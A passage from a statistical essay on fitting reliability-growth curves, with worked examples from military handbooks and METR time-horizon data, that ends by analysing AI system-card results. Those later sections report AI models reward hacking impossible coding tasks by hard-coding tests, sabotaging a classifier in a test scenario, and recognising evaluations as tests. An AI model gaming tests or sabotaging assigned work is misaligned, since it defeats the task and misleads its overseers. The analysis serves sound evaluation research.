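A more extreme case also passes. Suppose five failures arrive at 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45, then the developer removes their cause completely and the remaining 50 units pass without a failure. The fitted power law predicts 1.7 failures in the second half, where there were none, yet C² is only 0.103. Even ten failures spread evenly over the first half, with none afterwards, give 0.201, just under the 5% critical value of 0.212. The Laplace statistic for those ten failures is −2.74, strong evidence of improvement. An analyst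 who ran both tests would correctly report that failures became rarer, but wrongly report that they did so along a power law.

With two failures, the test can be worked out by hand. C² exceeds 0.175 only when the failures fall close together. If the earlier one is at unit 50 of 100, the later one has to come before about unit 53.4. If both failures came before a complete fix at the halfway point, the test would reject the power law only 12% of the time.

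Clusters of failures cause rejections in longer logs too. Five failures in consecutive units from 50 to 54, as a broken tool might produce, give a Cramér-von Mises statistic of 0.39, far above the 1% critical value. The transcripts are worth checking before abandoning the power law, because the failures may have had one cause and the model's underlying rate may have followed a power law.

The chi-square test, with one count per release, suits logs from frozen releases better than the Cramér-von Mises test because C², like the trend statistics, depends on the order of episodes within a release.

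### The handbook's example and the evidence on statistical power

The Department of Defense handbook applies the test to its two prototypes and gets a C² of 0.0915, below the critical value of 0.218, so the test does not reject the power law. Recomputing C² from the 27 failure times in the handbook's table gives 0.091, so the published value comes from those failures, not the 45 mentioned in the text. ReliaWiki's *Multiple Systems (Known Operating Times) Data Reference Example*, which checks software against an earlier edition of the handbook, gives the same statistic and critical value.

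The mix-up doesn't change the conclusion about fit, but it changes the reliability estimate by about a factor of two. The estimated mean time between failures at the end of the test is 8.07 hours in the handbook, which uses 45 failures, and 15.5 hours in ReliaWiki, which uses the 27 listed. A satisfactory fit statistic therefore doesn't rule out an error this large in the reliability estimate.

It also matters how often the test rejects a wrong curve when there are more than five failures. Park and Kim (1992), in *Goodness-of-fit tests for the power-law process*, generated failures from a log-linear intensity and recorded how often each of three tests rejected the power law. The tests were Cramér-von Mises, Anderson-Darling and Kolmogorov-Smirnov, which uses only the largest gap between the data and the fitted curve. Every simulated log ended at a failure. The tests had "acceptable power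 for some parameter values", and Cramér-von Mises had the most power in logs of 20 or more failures.

The qualification about parameter values is expected, because a log-linear intensity that changes slowly is nearly constant, and a constant rate is itself a power law with β = 1. The test can therefore hardly distinguish the two models when the trend is mild. The study supports choosing Cramér-von Mises for a log of 20 or more failures, but it does not show that the test can detect a wrong curve in a log of five.

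Software output can make a pass look like stronger evidence than it is. JMP, a statistics package, runs the Cramér-von Mises test on exact failure times and the chi-square test on intervals. It computes p-values only up to 0.25 and reports anything larger as "at least 0.25", which is what a user would see for both logs in the table above. The test does reject power laws when the data are clear enough, as in JMP's example of a turbine engine design, where the p-value is below 0.01.

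### The chi-square test for counts

For counts per interval or per release, the handbook first fits the power law to the counts by maximum likelihood. The expected number of failures between cumulative exposures tᵢ₋₁ and tᵢ is then

Eᵢ = λ(tᵢ^β − tᵢ₋₁^β),

and the test statistic compares these with the observed counts Oᵢ:

χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² / Eᵢ.

Before computing the chi-square statistic, the analyst merges neighbouring groups until the expected number of failures in each is at least five, because the chi-square approximation is poor for smaller expected numbers. If K groups remain, the statistic has K − 2 degrees of freedom. Fitting the scale λ removes one degree of freedom by making the expected total equal the observed total, and fitting β removes another.

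With two releases, the chi-square test has no degrees of freedom, because some power law fits any two counts above zero exactly. For example, a power law with β = 0.77 exactly fits 20 failures in the first thousand episodes and 14 in the second. Three releases leave one degree of freedom, and each further release adds one, provided that no groups have to be merged. The test needs at least three groups with five expected failures each, or 15 failures in total. At an average of 2 failures per thousand episodes, collecting that many takes about 7,500 episodes.

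The handbook's main example is the inspected aircraft with 49 failures in five intervals. The fit gives β = 0.753 and λ = 1.53.

| Flight hours | Observed failures | Expected failures | Contribution to χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 13 | 14.59 | 0.17 |
| 20–40 | 16 | 9.99 | 3.62 |
| 40–60 | 5 | 8.77 | 1.62 |
| 60–80 | 8 | 8.07 | 0.00 |
| 80–100 | 7 | 7.58 | 0.04 |

Every interval has more than five expected failures, so the test keeps all five intervals and has 3 degrees of freedom. The chi-square statistic is 5.5, below the 5% critical value of 7.8, and the p-value is 0.14. Almost all of the misfit comes from the second and third intervals, where expected failures decline steadily but observed failures rose from 13 to 16 and then dropped to 5.

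The result depends on the grouping. If the analyst merged the first two intervals, the excess in the second would partly cancel the shortfall in the first, and χ² would fall to about 2.5 on 2 degrees of freedom (p = 0.29). The rule about five expected failures can justify merging intervals, but a large contribution from one interval can't. Releases have natural boundaries, so the analyst has less freedom to choose the grouping.

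### When there are too few failures to test

According to the handbook, its model for pass-or-fail trials cannot be tested for fit when failures are few. The handbook's worked example has this problem. The four configurations failed 16 times in 68 trials, and their expected failures under the fitted curve are 4.7, 4.5, 3.1 and 3.8, all below five. Merging neighbouring configurations to reach five leaves two groups, with 9.1 and 6.9 expected failures, and the chi-square test then has no degrees of freedom.

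For such data, the Department of Defense suggests using the overall success rate instead of the growth curve, on the assumption that the latest configuration is at least as reliable as the earlier ones. In the example, the pooled failure rate is 24%, while the curve estimates 19% for the last configuration. A developer with a handful of failures across several releases could do the same. The pooled rate ignores any improvement between releases, but it doesn't depend on a curve that can't be checked against the data. If a later release might be worse than an earlier one, the pooled rate may no longer be conservative.

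### What the test can detect with three or four releases

In the running example, four releases had 20, 14, 11 and 7 failures in 1,000 episodes each. The fitted power law has β = 0.66 and expected counts of 20.7, 12.1, 10.1 and 9.0. The chi-square statistic is 0.85 on 2 degrees of freedom, well below the critical value of 6.0, so the test does not reject the power law.

Counts of 30, 8, 7 and 7 pass by an even wider margin. Their best power law has β = 0.41 and expected counts of 29.6, 9.6, 7.0 and 5.7, which gives a statistic of 0.56. Yet the natural interpretation of these counts is one large improvement followed by a plateau. In a fifth evaluation of the same length, the forecast is about 4.9 failures under the power law and 7 under a plateau. If the plateau were real, with rates in exactly these proportions, the test would need about 900 failures in total to have an 80% chance of rejecting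 the power law.

A power law is easiest to reject when the failure rate stays level and then falls sharply, because a power law with β below 1 always falls fastest at the start. Three releases with equal exposure and 15, 15 and 5 failures give a chi-square statistic of 3.95, just above the critical value of 3.84 for 1 degree of freedom. Nearly the same pattern with 10, 10 and 3 failures gives only 3.0, so the test does not reject the power law. The test needs about 70 failures across the three evaluations to have 80% power against a rate that stays level for two releases and then falls by two-thirds.

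Noise between releases becomes a problem again when more failures are collected. If the four releases had failed 200, 140, 110 and 70 times in 10,000 episodes each, the same proportions as before, the statistic would be ten times larger, at 8.5, and the test would reject the power law (p = 0.014). However, that p-value assumes Poisson variation. If differences in test setup typically shift each release's measured rate by 10%, the overdispersion factor is about 2.3, and dividing by it reduces the statistic to about 3.7, which is no longer significant. With 30% shifts, the statistic falls to about 0.7. An analyst therefore needs to know the size of the setup noise before giving a rejection much weight.

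### What "the model is accepted" can mean

The Department of Defense accepts the power law for the aircraft data because the chi-square statistic, 5.5, is below the critical value of 7.8. By the same reasoning, it would also have to accept a constant failure rate. With 9.8 failures expected in every interval, the statistic is 8.4 on 4 degrees of freedom, below the critical value of 9.5. At the end of the test, the failure rate is 0.49 per flight hour under the constant-rate model and 0.38 under the power law.

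A developer who tests for improvement at the 1% level instead of the 5% level needs stronger evidence to claim it, but moving a goodness-of-fit test from 5% to 1% makes it easier for the developer's curve to pass, since the critical value for five failures rises from 0.199 to 0.30. The 20% column of Crow's table is stricter, and an analyst with few failures has good reason to use it, although both five-failure logs in the table above also pass at that level.

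A useful report gives the statistic, its p-value, the number of failures and at least one other curve that would also have passed. For the aircraft, an analyst could report that 49 failures in five intervals are compatible with a power law with β = 0.75 (p = 0.14) and, on the same test, with a constant rate (p = 0.08). For the five-failure log, the analyst could report that the power law passed, and that it would probably also have passed if a single fix had ended the failures.

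## Telling a power law from other curves

The aircraft data passed the chi-square test both for a power law and for a constant failure rate. To choose between curves that pass, an analyst has to fit each one to the same counts and account for how many parameters it has. The Department of Defense handbook is little help here, because its models for tracking growth are all based on the power law.

### Six curves and what each would mean

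The formulas give the expected failures in release i when every release has the same exposure.

| Curve | Expected failures in release i | What it would mean for AI releases |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | a | The developer's changes have not affected this failure |
| Power law | a(i^β − (i−1)^β) | Each doubling of total exposure cuts the failure intensity by the same percentage |
| Log-linear decline | a r^(i−1) | Each release removes the same share of the failures that remain |
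| One step | a up to some release, b after it | One change, such as a new training method, did all the work |
| Decline to a floor | c + a r^(i−1) | Fixes work, but some failures are out of their reach |
| Improvement, then reversal | The logarithm of the count follows a parabola | New capabilities or side effects of training undo early gains |

Some of these shapes can come from the measurement. If a grader wrongly flags 5 of every 1,000 clean episodes, the measured rate will level off near 5 per thousand no matter how good the model becomes. A change of test suite can produce a single step in the curve.

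The power law depends on exposure, so testing the third release for twice as long would lower the prediction for the fourth, even if the developer's work were the same. A fixed percentage decline per release is a more natural starting point.

### Refitting the aircraft data

The aircraft had 13, 16, 5, 8 and 7 failures in five intervals of 20 flight hours. Suppose that these were five AI releases with equal exposure. The analyst fits each curve by maximum likelihood and measures the remaining misfit by the deviance,

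D = 2 Σ Oᵢ ln(Oᵢ/Eᵢ),

where Oᵢ is the observed count and Eᵢ the fitted one. The deviance is zero for a perfect fit and otherwise behaves much like the chi-square statistic.

| Curve | Quantities estimated | Deviance | AIC | Forecast for the tenth release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1 | 8.35 | 10.35 | 9.8 |
| Power law, β = 0.75 | 2 | 5.20 | 9.20 | 6.3 |
| Log-linear, 19% fall per release | 2 | 4.23 | 8.23 | 2.2 |
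| One step, after the second release | 3 | 1.03 | 7.03 | 6.7 |
| Decline to a floor | 3 | 4.15 | 10.15 | about 5 |
| Improvement, then reversal | 3 | 4.15 | 10.15 | about 7 |

All six curves pass the chi-square test at the 5% level. The power law has the second-largest deviance, after the constant rate.

A likelihood ratio test can compare two curves when one is a special case of the other. A constant rate is a power law with β = 1, so the test compares the difference between their deviances with a chi-square distribution with 1 degree of freedom, for the power law's one extra parameter. The difference is 3.15, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.08. The 95% interval for β, from 0.53 to 1.03, includes 1.

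Even this result depends on which curve the constant rate is tested against. A constant rate is also a special case of the log-linear curve, with r = 1, and comparing the two gives a difference in deviance of 4.12 and a p-value of 0.04. At the 5% level, an analyst would conclude that failures became rarer if the alternative is a log-linear decline, but would reach no conclusion if it is a power law. A one-sided test, chosen in advance, would reject the constant rate in both cases.

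### AIC and its small-sample correction

The likelihood ratio test can't compare the power law with the log-linear curve, because neither is a special case of the other. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) can. A fitted curve always looks better on the data that produced it than it would on new data, and on average each estimated quantity inflates the logarithm of the likelihood, ln L, by about 1. AIC subtracts this advantage and multiplies by −2:

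AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of estimated quantities. Lower values are better. For fits to the same counts, the deviance plus 2k differs from AIC only by a constant, so the table uses that sum.

The step has the lowest AIC, even though its penalty counts both the position of the change and the two rates. On the usual scale, e to the power of minus half the difference in AIC, the log-linear curve has about half as much support as the step, and the power law has about a third as much. These differences are small, and AIC ranks only the candidates the analyst included.

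Part of the step's advantage comes from hindsight. If the developer had announced before the evaluations that it was changing its training method after the second release, the step's position would not need to be estimated. The AIC would then fall to 5.03, and a likelihood ratio test against a constant rate would give a p-value of 0.007. An analyst who noticed the drop in the rate afterwards has in effect tried all four possible positions, which could raise the p-value to about 0.03. A developer can avoid this problem by recording in advance which releases include a major change.

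With few data points, many analysts use a corrected version, AICc, which adds

2k(k + 1) / (n − k − 1),

where n is the number of data points. If n is 5, the correction adds 1.3 for a curve with one estimated quantity, 6 for two and 24 for three. The constant rate then wins with 11.7, ahead of the log-linear curve at 14.2, the power law at 15.2 and the step at 31.0. If n is instead the number of failures, 49, the correction never exceeds 0.6 and the step still wins.

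The small-sample correction to AIC comes from regression with normally distributed noise, where the analyst estimates the size of the noise from the same points. Poisson counts don't need that estimate, so plain AIC is the better guide for counts without extra noise. The correction does apply to a series of scores without denominators, and the noise counts as one more estimated quantity. A straight line then has three (slope, intercept and noise), so with four releases the correction divides by zero.

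Noise between releases removes most of the differences between the curves. If variation in prompts and setup typically shifted each release's measured rate by 30%, the overdispersion factor would be about 1.9. Dividing the deviances by this factor gives nearly equal AIC values of 6.4 for the constant rate, 6.8 for the power law, 6.3 for the log-linear curve and 6.5 for the step. The p-value for β = 1 rises from 0.08 to 0.20.

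If the power law fitted to the aircraft data were exactly true, it would fit a new set of five counts totaling 49 failures better than the log-linear curve only about 63% of the time, by a normal approximation, compared with 50% for guessing. Choosing correctly 80% of the time would take about 340 failures, and 95% would take about 1,300.

### Forecasts that depend on the curve

The six curves describe the same five counts but forecast between 2.2 and 9.8 failures in the tenth release. The power law's forecasts alone vary almost as much, from 3.8 to 10.3 across the 95% interval for β.

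One more release would not be enough to tell the curves apart. The forecasts for the sixth release are 7.2 failures under the power law, 5.0 under the log-linear curve, 6.7 under a single step and 9.8 at a constant rate, while a Poisson count with a mean of 7 has a standard deviation of 2.6. Five more releases would help more, though they still would not distinguish the power law from the step. The forecasts for total failures across those five are 34 under the power law, 17 under the log-linear curve, 33 under the step and 49 at a constant rate.

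The curves differ most in how long they predict it will take to reach a target. If the target is two failures per release, the log-linear curve reaches it at the eleventh release, the power law takes about a thousand releases, and the single-step curve never reaches it. The log-linear forecast is most likely to lead a developer to promise too much, because it assumes that the next fix will remove as large a share of failures as the last, when the easiest problems may already be fixed.

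### NASA's case for a decline to a constant rate

Some reliability engineers expect the failure rate to stop declining. In the NASA paper *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, Jones argues that most systems have a short period of frequent early failures and then a long period at a constant low rate. Jones's explanation is that the faults that often cause failures show up early, so engineers find and remove them first. The remaining faults cause failures less often, so each one takes longer to find.

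His main example is a set of 56 failures that Crow used to illustrate reliability growth. The first five came at 0.7, 3.7, 13.2, 15.0 and 17.6 units of test time. Jones works with Duane's cumulative failure rate, n(t)/t, which starts at 1.43 and settles near 0.135. He subtracts 0.135 from each early value and fits a power law to what is left of the first ten. The exponent is −0.96, close to the −1 that he expects if a batch of early faults disappears and never returns. (He calls the decline exponential, but the curve he fits is a power law.)

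He then applies the method to 13 other data sets from military handbooks and a journal article. Ten of the 14 show a falling cumulative rate, and nine of those have a final exponent between 0.93 and 1.18 in absolute value. Their final rates average 17% of their initial rates, and the early period typically includes about six failures.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The initial rate in each data set is the reciprocal of the time to the first failure, so it depends on a single event. Even if a system's failure rate is constant, there is a roughly 60% chance that its first failure comes early enough to make the initial rate higher than the final one. Among 14 such systems, we would expect eight or nine to show "growth" by this measure, and there is about a one-in-three chance that ten or more would.

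The exponent near −1 has a similar problem. Subtracting a constant c from the cumulative rate leaves

n(t)/t − c = (n(t) − ct) / t,

which is the excess of early failures over the constant-rate expectation, divided by time. If a log begins with a few extra failures and the excess then stays about the same, the result falls as 1/t whether the extra failures came from faults that engineers removed or from chance. At a constant rate of 0.135, five or more failures in the first 17.6 units would happen about 9% of the time.

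Jones also shows how to estimate the constant from only the first five failures, by adjusting it until the exponent reaches −1. In his trials, constants of 0, 0.16 and 0.22 give exponents of −0.55, −0.84 and −1.23. He settles on 0.1965, about 46% higher than the 0.135 that fits the full log. Because this procedure assumes the two-phase curve, it can't be evidence for it.

The idea behind the floor is still reasonable. Software evidence also suggests that faults differ in how often they cause failures. On a set of real software failures, the fit test by Can and colleagues rejects the Jelinski-Moranda model, in which every fault contributes equally to the failure rate, in favour of the Littlewood model, which lets faults differ. Unequal faults explain why progress slows, but they don't imply that it stops. To show that a floor exists, Jones would have to fit a constant rate, a power law and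 a decline to a floor to the same failure times and compare their likelihoods. In the aircraft data, adding a floor to the log-linear curve lowers the deviance by only 0.08, far less than the penalty of 2 for the extra parameter.

### A longer AI series: METR's time horizons

The best-studied long series of AI releases is METR's record of time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time. It measures capability, and a model with a longer horizon may misbehave more or less often than its predecessor, so the series can't show whether misbehaviour is becoming rarer. But it does show how well researchers can identify the shape of a curve when they have many releases and thousands of task attempts.

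METR fits an exponential curve, in which the horizon doubles after a fixed number of days, the counterpart of a log-linear decline. In January, METR (2026) expanded its test suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The last column below shows Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon extended at each rate.

| Models included from | Doubling time, new suite | Doubling time, old suite | Implied horizon one year after Claude Opus 4.5 |
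|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 197 days | 196 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 165 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 109 days | 93 hours |

The doubling time more than halves as the starting year moves later, and the one-year forecast changes by a factor of almost five. If growth were exponential throughout, the starting year would affect these estimates only through noise. A developer who chooses which releases to include in a failure trend can shift the results in the same way, and the shift is harder to detect with fewer data points.

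Part of the change comes from the new test suite. Two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower on it than before, while GPT-5 scored 55% higher, which makes the trend since 2023 steeper although those models did not change. The two suites also cover slightly different sets of models, and METR suspects that the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Dror Poleg reports on his site Old/New that later METR fits, with data to April 2026, give doubling times of about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023.

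**The case for levelling off.** *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, the last from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025. The curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the curve's shape from the effect of the fitting method. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss counts the same for a weak model as for a strong one. The S-curve was fitted by minimising errors in minutes, the same unit as the comparison, so the strongest models count most. The S-curve also has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems, say they aim to show that a plateau is plausible, and say that data alone can't rule out either view.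 *Position*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, has a firmer subtitle, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", but its abstract repeats that the goal is not a rigorous forecast.

Later models provide a check on the S-curve. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's old suite gave 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 for Grok 4, released in July, so the ceiling must be near 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 289 minutes on that suite, though with an interval from 110 to 1,268, and in March METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog post from May, makes the same objection, that the next model released was far off the predicted curve.

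Ge and colleagues also proposed a second curve, which these results neither confirm nor rule out. It multiplies two S-curves, one for a model's basic ability and one for the gains from training it to reason. The product of several such curves can keep growing rapidly until the last one flattens. Their curve stays close to METR's projection until about July 2026 and then levels off. METR's chart ended in May 2026 (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*), so it can't test a plateau that begins later.

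Astral Codex Ten suggests that people who don't know what drives a trend should, by default, expect it to last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Dating the AI trend from 2019 gives seven more years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two. The forecast depends on the chosen start date. Someone who believes that the current, faster growth began in 2024 would expect a little over two more years. For a developer with three releases from the past year, the rule forecasts one more year and gives no information about the shape of the curve.

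The forum post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curve shapes using a single statistical model of tasks and AI models together. It scored each curve by an estimate of how well it predicts results left out of the fit, which is also what AIC approximates. The scores differed by at most about 6 points, and the post treats the four curves as fitting equally well, although they give different dates for when the horizon will reach a month of human work.

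| Shape of growth | Average forecast for a one-month horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 |
| Faster than exponential (quadratic) | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 |
| Power law in time | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never reaches it | – |

A METR researcher replied that the analysis had left out the models from before 2023, which would probably fit some of these shapes badly. When the post's author refitted the curves to all the models, the differences shrank to about 3 points, although the older models added a kink that no single smooth curve follows well. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The estimated date hardly moved from the author's starting assumption, which means the data contained almost no information about it.

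In a discussion under the post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, another forecaster cites AIC in support of a hyperbolic trend, which also reaches infinity at a finite date. That trend is in a different quantity, the horizon relative to human reliability on tasks of the same length, and the forecaster agrees that METR's own measure probably grows exponentially. AIC can only compare curves fitted to the same data, so it can't decide between an exponential trend in one quantity and a hyperbolic trend in another.

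The newest models have the most influence on whether a curve appears to bend, and their horizons are the least certain. In March, METR (2026) fitted about a dozen alternative curves for how success falls with task length and found that reasonable choices lower recent horizons by up to 35%. At a doubling time of 89 days, that is almost two months of growth. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, a strictly better performance, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. Using only private tasks lowered the estimate to about 7 hours. The rule for scoring cheating can matter even more, as the estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

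METR's analysis assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. They found that difficulty barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They don't dispute that growth is exponential, but leading models crossed this flat range mostly during 2024, so the short doubling time since then may partly reflect the choice of tasks rather than faster progress.

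## Applying the tests to published results from successive AI releases

Developers usually publish a system card with each major model, describing its capabilities and safety test results. A trend analysis needs cards that report the same unchanged test of one kind of misbehaviour for at least four releases, with failure counts and exposures or at least intervals, and few published series come close to meeting these requirements.

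Anthropic has published system cards for many releases, but several of its series of results break off or change partway. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* omits full results from a suite that tempts models into blackmail, murder or framing someone, because Haiku 4.5 often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests. Anthropic's automated audit of misaligned behaviour has continued, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the transcripts for Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored those for Opus 4.6. Anthropic reported in the Opus 4.6 card that Sonnet 4.5 was measurably more lenient when it believed that a Claude model had produced a transcript, while Opus 4.5 was hardly affected by this belief. The change of grader could therefore make a newer model look worse than it is.

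The Opus 4.6 card also reports results from one test on four releases, with 95% intervals. The test measures whether a model sabotages a classifier it is asked to write for internal use, in a scenario designed to make it dislike that use. Claude Opus 4.1 did so 0.8% of the time, and Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 never did. Whether this is evidence of improvement depends on the number of runs. If 0.8% means one sabotage in 125 runs, the count test gives a p-value of 0.25, because a single failure at a constant rate would fall in the first of four equal evaluations a quarter of the time. If it means eight in 1,000, the p-value is about 1 in 65,000. The rank test gives 0.25 in both cases. Any curve that drops to almost zero after the first release fits these results, so they can't be used to test a power law.

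### Anthropic's impossible tasks

The longest usable series comes from a test of reward hacking, in which a model meets the literal terms of a task with a shortcut that defeats its purpose. Anthropic gives a model coding problems that have no legitimate solution, so the model can only give up or cheat, and a classifier labels which it did. Anthropic tests each model with minimal instructions and again with a prompt that tells it not to hard-code the tests and to report unreasonable tasks.

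The Haiku 4.5 card covers five models. The online summary *Reward Hacking* gives reward hacking rates for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and the technology site All Things How gives them for Opus 4.7. The table lists the models in order of release, with the implied number of hacked tasks out of 40 in brackets.

| Release | Minimal instructions | Anti-hack prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 33% (13) | 5% (2) | Anthropic |
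| Claude Opus 4 | 85% (34) | 30% (12) | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% (32) | 45% (18) | Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% (21) | 20% (8) | Anthropic |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% (12) | 23% (9) | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% (18) | 37.5% (15) | *Reward Hacking* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% (15) | 20% (8) | *Reward Hacking* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% (18) | 12.5% (5) | All Things How |

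The figure of 40 runs is an inference. All sixteen rates are multiples of 2.5% after rounding, as they would be with 40 runs. The first five models' rates appear as whole percentages, and if the test had been much larger, ten whole percentages would all fit that pattern only about once in 10,000 times.

The series is less uniform than the table suggests. It skips Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released between Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The figures for the last three models come from secondary accounts, so an analyst would have to confirm in the original cards that the classifier, prompt wording and safeguards stayed the same. Reasoning effort may also have changed, since Anthropic raised the default in its coding tool when it launched Opus 4.7. According to a September 2025 entry in the Opus 4 card's change log, Anthropic (2025) had published wrong numbers for this test, so an analyst who copied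 the original card would have started the series from the wrong value.

The eight models also do not form one line of development. Anthropic's Haiku models are small and its Opus models large, and a weak model may give up on an impossible task only because it cannot find a way to cheat. The analysis therefore starts with the four Opus models, which are the closest to one product with successive corrections. It assumes that the test did not change.

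### Count test and rank test

With minimal instructions, the four Opus models hacked 34, 32, 18 and 18 of the 40 tasks. Rates this high require the Cochran-Armitage version of the count test, which gives z = −4.56 (one-sided p < 0.001). The Poisson formula gives z = −2.75. If each run is independent, hacking under minimal instructions became rarer.

With the anti-hack prompt, the counts are 12, 18, 15 and 5. The same test gives z = −1.83, with a p-value of 0.034 one-sided or 0.07 two-sided. The developer could claim improvement at the 5% level only if it had chosen the one-sided test beforehand. A general test of whether the four rates are equal gives a statistic of 10.8 on 3 degrees of freedom (p = 0.013). The trend accounts for less than a third of that statistic, and the rates differ mostly because hacking rose and then fell.

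The rank test supports neither claim. Under minimal instructions the rates are 85%, 80%, 45% and 45%, and the tie between the last two leaves only 12 distinct orders. The observed order is the most favourable to a trend, so the p-value is 1/12, or 0.083. With the anti-hack prompt, two of the six pairs are in the wrong order and the p-value is 0.38. An analyst who had the published percentages but not the number of runs could not claim a trend on either measure.

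### Correcting for noise between releases

The earlier formula for the overdispersion factor applies to rare failures. For a failure that happens about half the time, it is simpler to let the setup shift the odds of failure. If c is the typical proportional shift in the odds, n is the number of runs per release and p is the pooled failure rate, then approximately

φ = 1 + c² × n × p(1 − p).

For rare failures this reduces to the formula for counts. The table shows the corrected results for the four Opus models.

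| c | Minimal instructions | Anti-hack prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | z = −4.56, p < 0.001 | z = −1.83, p = 0.034 |
| 0.3 | z = −3.37, p < 0.001 | z = −1.37, p = 0.085 |
| 0.55 | z = −2.34, p = 0.010 | z = −0.97, p = 0.17 |

The anti-hack prompt cut the odds of hacking by a factor of 13 for Opus 4, 5 for Opus 4.1, 1.4 for Opus 4.6 and 6 for Opus 4.7. The value of 0.55 is roughly the c that this much variation would imply, after allowing for sampling noise, if the two prompts were interchangeable setups. It probably overstates the noise from ordinary rewording, because one prompt tests whether a model cheats unprompted and the other whether it cheats after being told not to. The estimate also uses only four numbers, and a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom would raise the p-value for minimal instructions from 0.010 to 0.05.

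The improvement under minimal instructions holds after a moderate correction, but the improvement under the anti-hack prompt does not, so a careful analyst would not analyze that measure further.

### Testing the power law against other curves

The best-fitting power law for the minimal-instruction counts has a growth exponent of about 0.78 and gives expected counts of 34.8, 24.7, 22.0 and 20.4 hacked tasks. The observed second count, 32, is well above the fitted 24.7. The deviance is 8.4 on 2 degrees of freedom (p = 0.015), so the test rejects the power law. The chi-square formula for Poisson counts gives only 3.1 (p = 0.21), which would not reject it. Allowing for between-release noise weakens the rejection, and a c of 0.3 raises the deviance test's p-value to about 0.10.

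The next table compares the rival curves on both measures.

| Curve | Quantities estimated | Minimal instructions: deviance, AIC | Anti-hack prompt: deviance, AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1 | 25.6, 27.6 | 11.8, 13.8 |
| Power law | 2 | 8.4, 12.4 | 11.1, 15.1 |
| Odds fall by the same percentage per release | 2 | 3.9, 7.9 | 8.4, 12.4 |
| One step, at the best position | 3 | 0.3, 6.3 | 1.9, 7.9 |
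| Parabola in the log odds | 3 | 3.2, 9.2 | 0.0, 6.0 |

With minimal instructions, a single step after Opus 4.1 has the lowest AIC, and a steady fall in the odds of about 52% per release (95% interval 33% to 65%) has the next lowest. With the anti-hack prompt, a rise followed by a fall fits almost perfectly, and the power law fits worse than a constant rate. The best single step with that prompt comes after Opus 4.6, so the date of the supposed fix depends on the prompt.

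The drop after Opus 4.1 occurs where the source of the figures changes from the Haiku 4.5 card to accounts of later cards, so a new classifier or a reworded prompt could have produced it. However, the Haiku 4.5 card lists 21 hacked tasks for Sonnet 4.5 and 32 for Opus 4.1 (one-sided p = 0.005). Some of the drop therefore appears within a single published table, although between models of different sizes.

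For the next Opus model under minimal instructions, the forecast hacking rate is 24% if the odds keep falling at the same pace, 45% if the decline was a single step, and 48% under the power law. The series supports the claim that, when nobody told them not to, the Opus models hacked less often by 2026 than in mid-2025, but it does not support any particular growth curve or forecast.

### How the choice of models changes the answer

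Using every model in the table would double the number of releases, but the answer then depends on where the series begins.

| Models included | Minimal instructions | Anti-hack prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Four Opus models | z = −4.56 | z = −1.83 |
| Five models in the Haiku 4.5 card | z = −1.51 | z = +1.16 |
| All eight models | z = −2.71 | z = −0.20 |
| All except Haiku 3.5 | z = −5.09 | z = −2.29 |

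With the anti-hack prompt, the eight models show no significant trend (p = 0.42), but removing the oldest, Haiku 3.5, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.011. Haiku 3.5 hacked only two tasks under that prompt, the fewest of the eight. One could defend either excluding or keeping such a small, old model, and only a choice made before seeing the results would settle the question.

A second test in the Haiku 4.5 card looks more favourable. On coding tasks prone to reward hacking, the classifier flagged 60% of Haiku 3.5's solutions, 16% of Opus 4's, 14% of Opus 4.1's, 1% of Sonnet 4.5's and 6% of Haiku 4.5's. One pair is out of order, which gives a rank-test p-value of 0.042. But Anthropic hand-picked tasks that earlier models, including Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, tended to hack, and later added more that Opus 4 had hacked. As with a suite tuned on its first release, this selection should make the next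 model look better even if nothing improved. It cannot explain the 60% for Haiku 3.5, which was not among the models Anthropic named. On the subset with hidden tests, the rates were 38%, 6%, 7%, 1% and 3%, and the p-value rises to 0.12.

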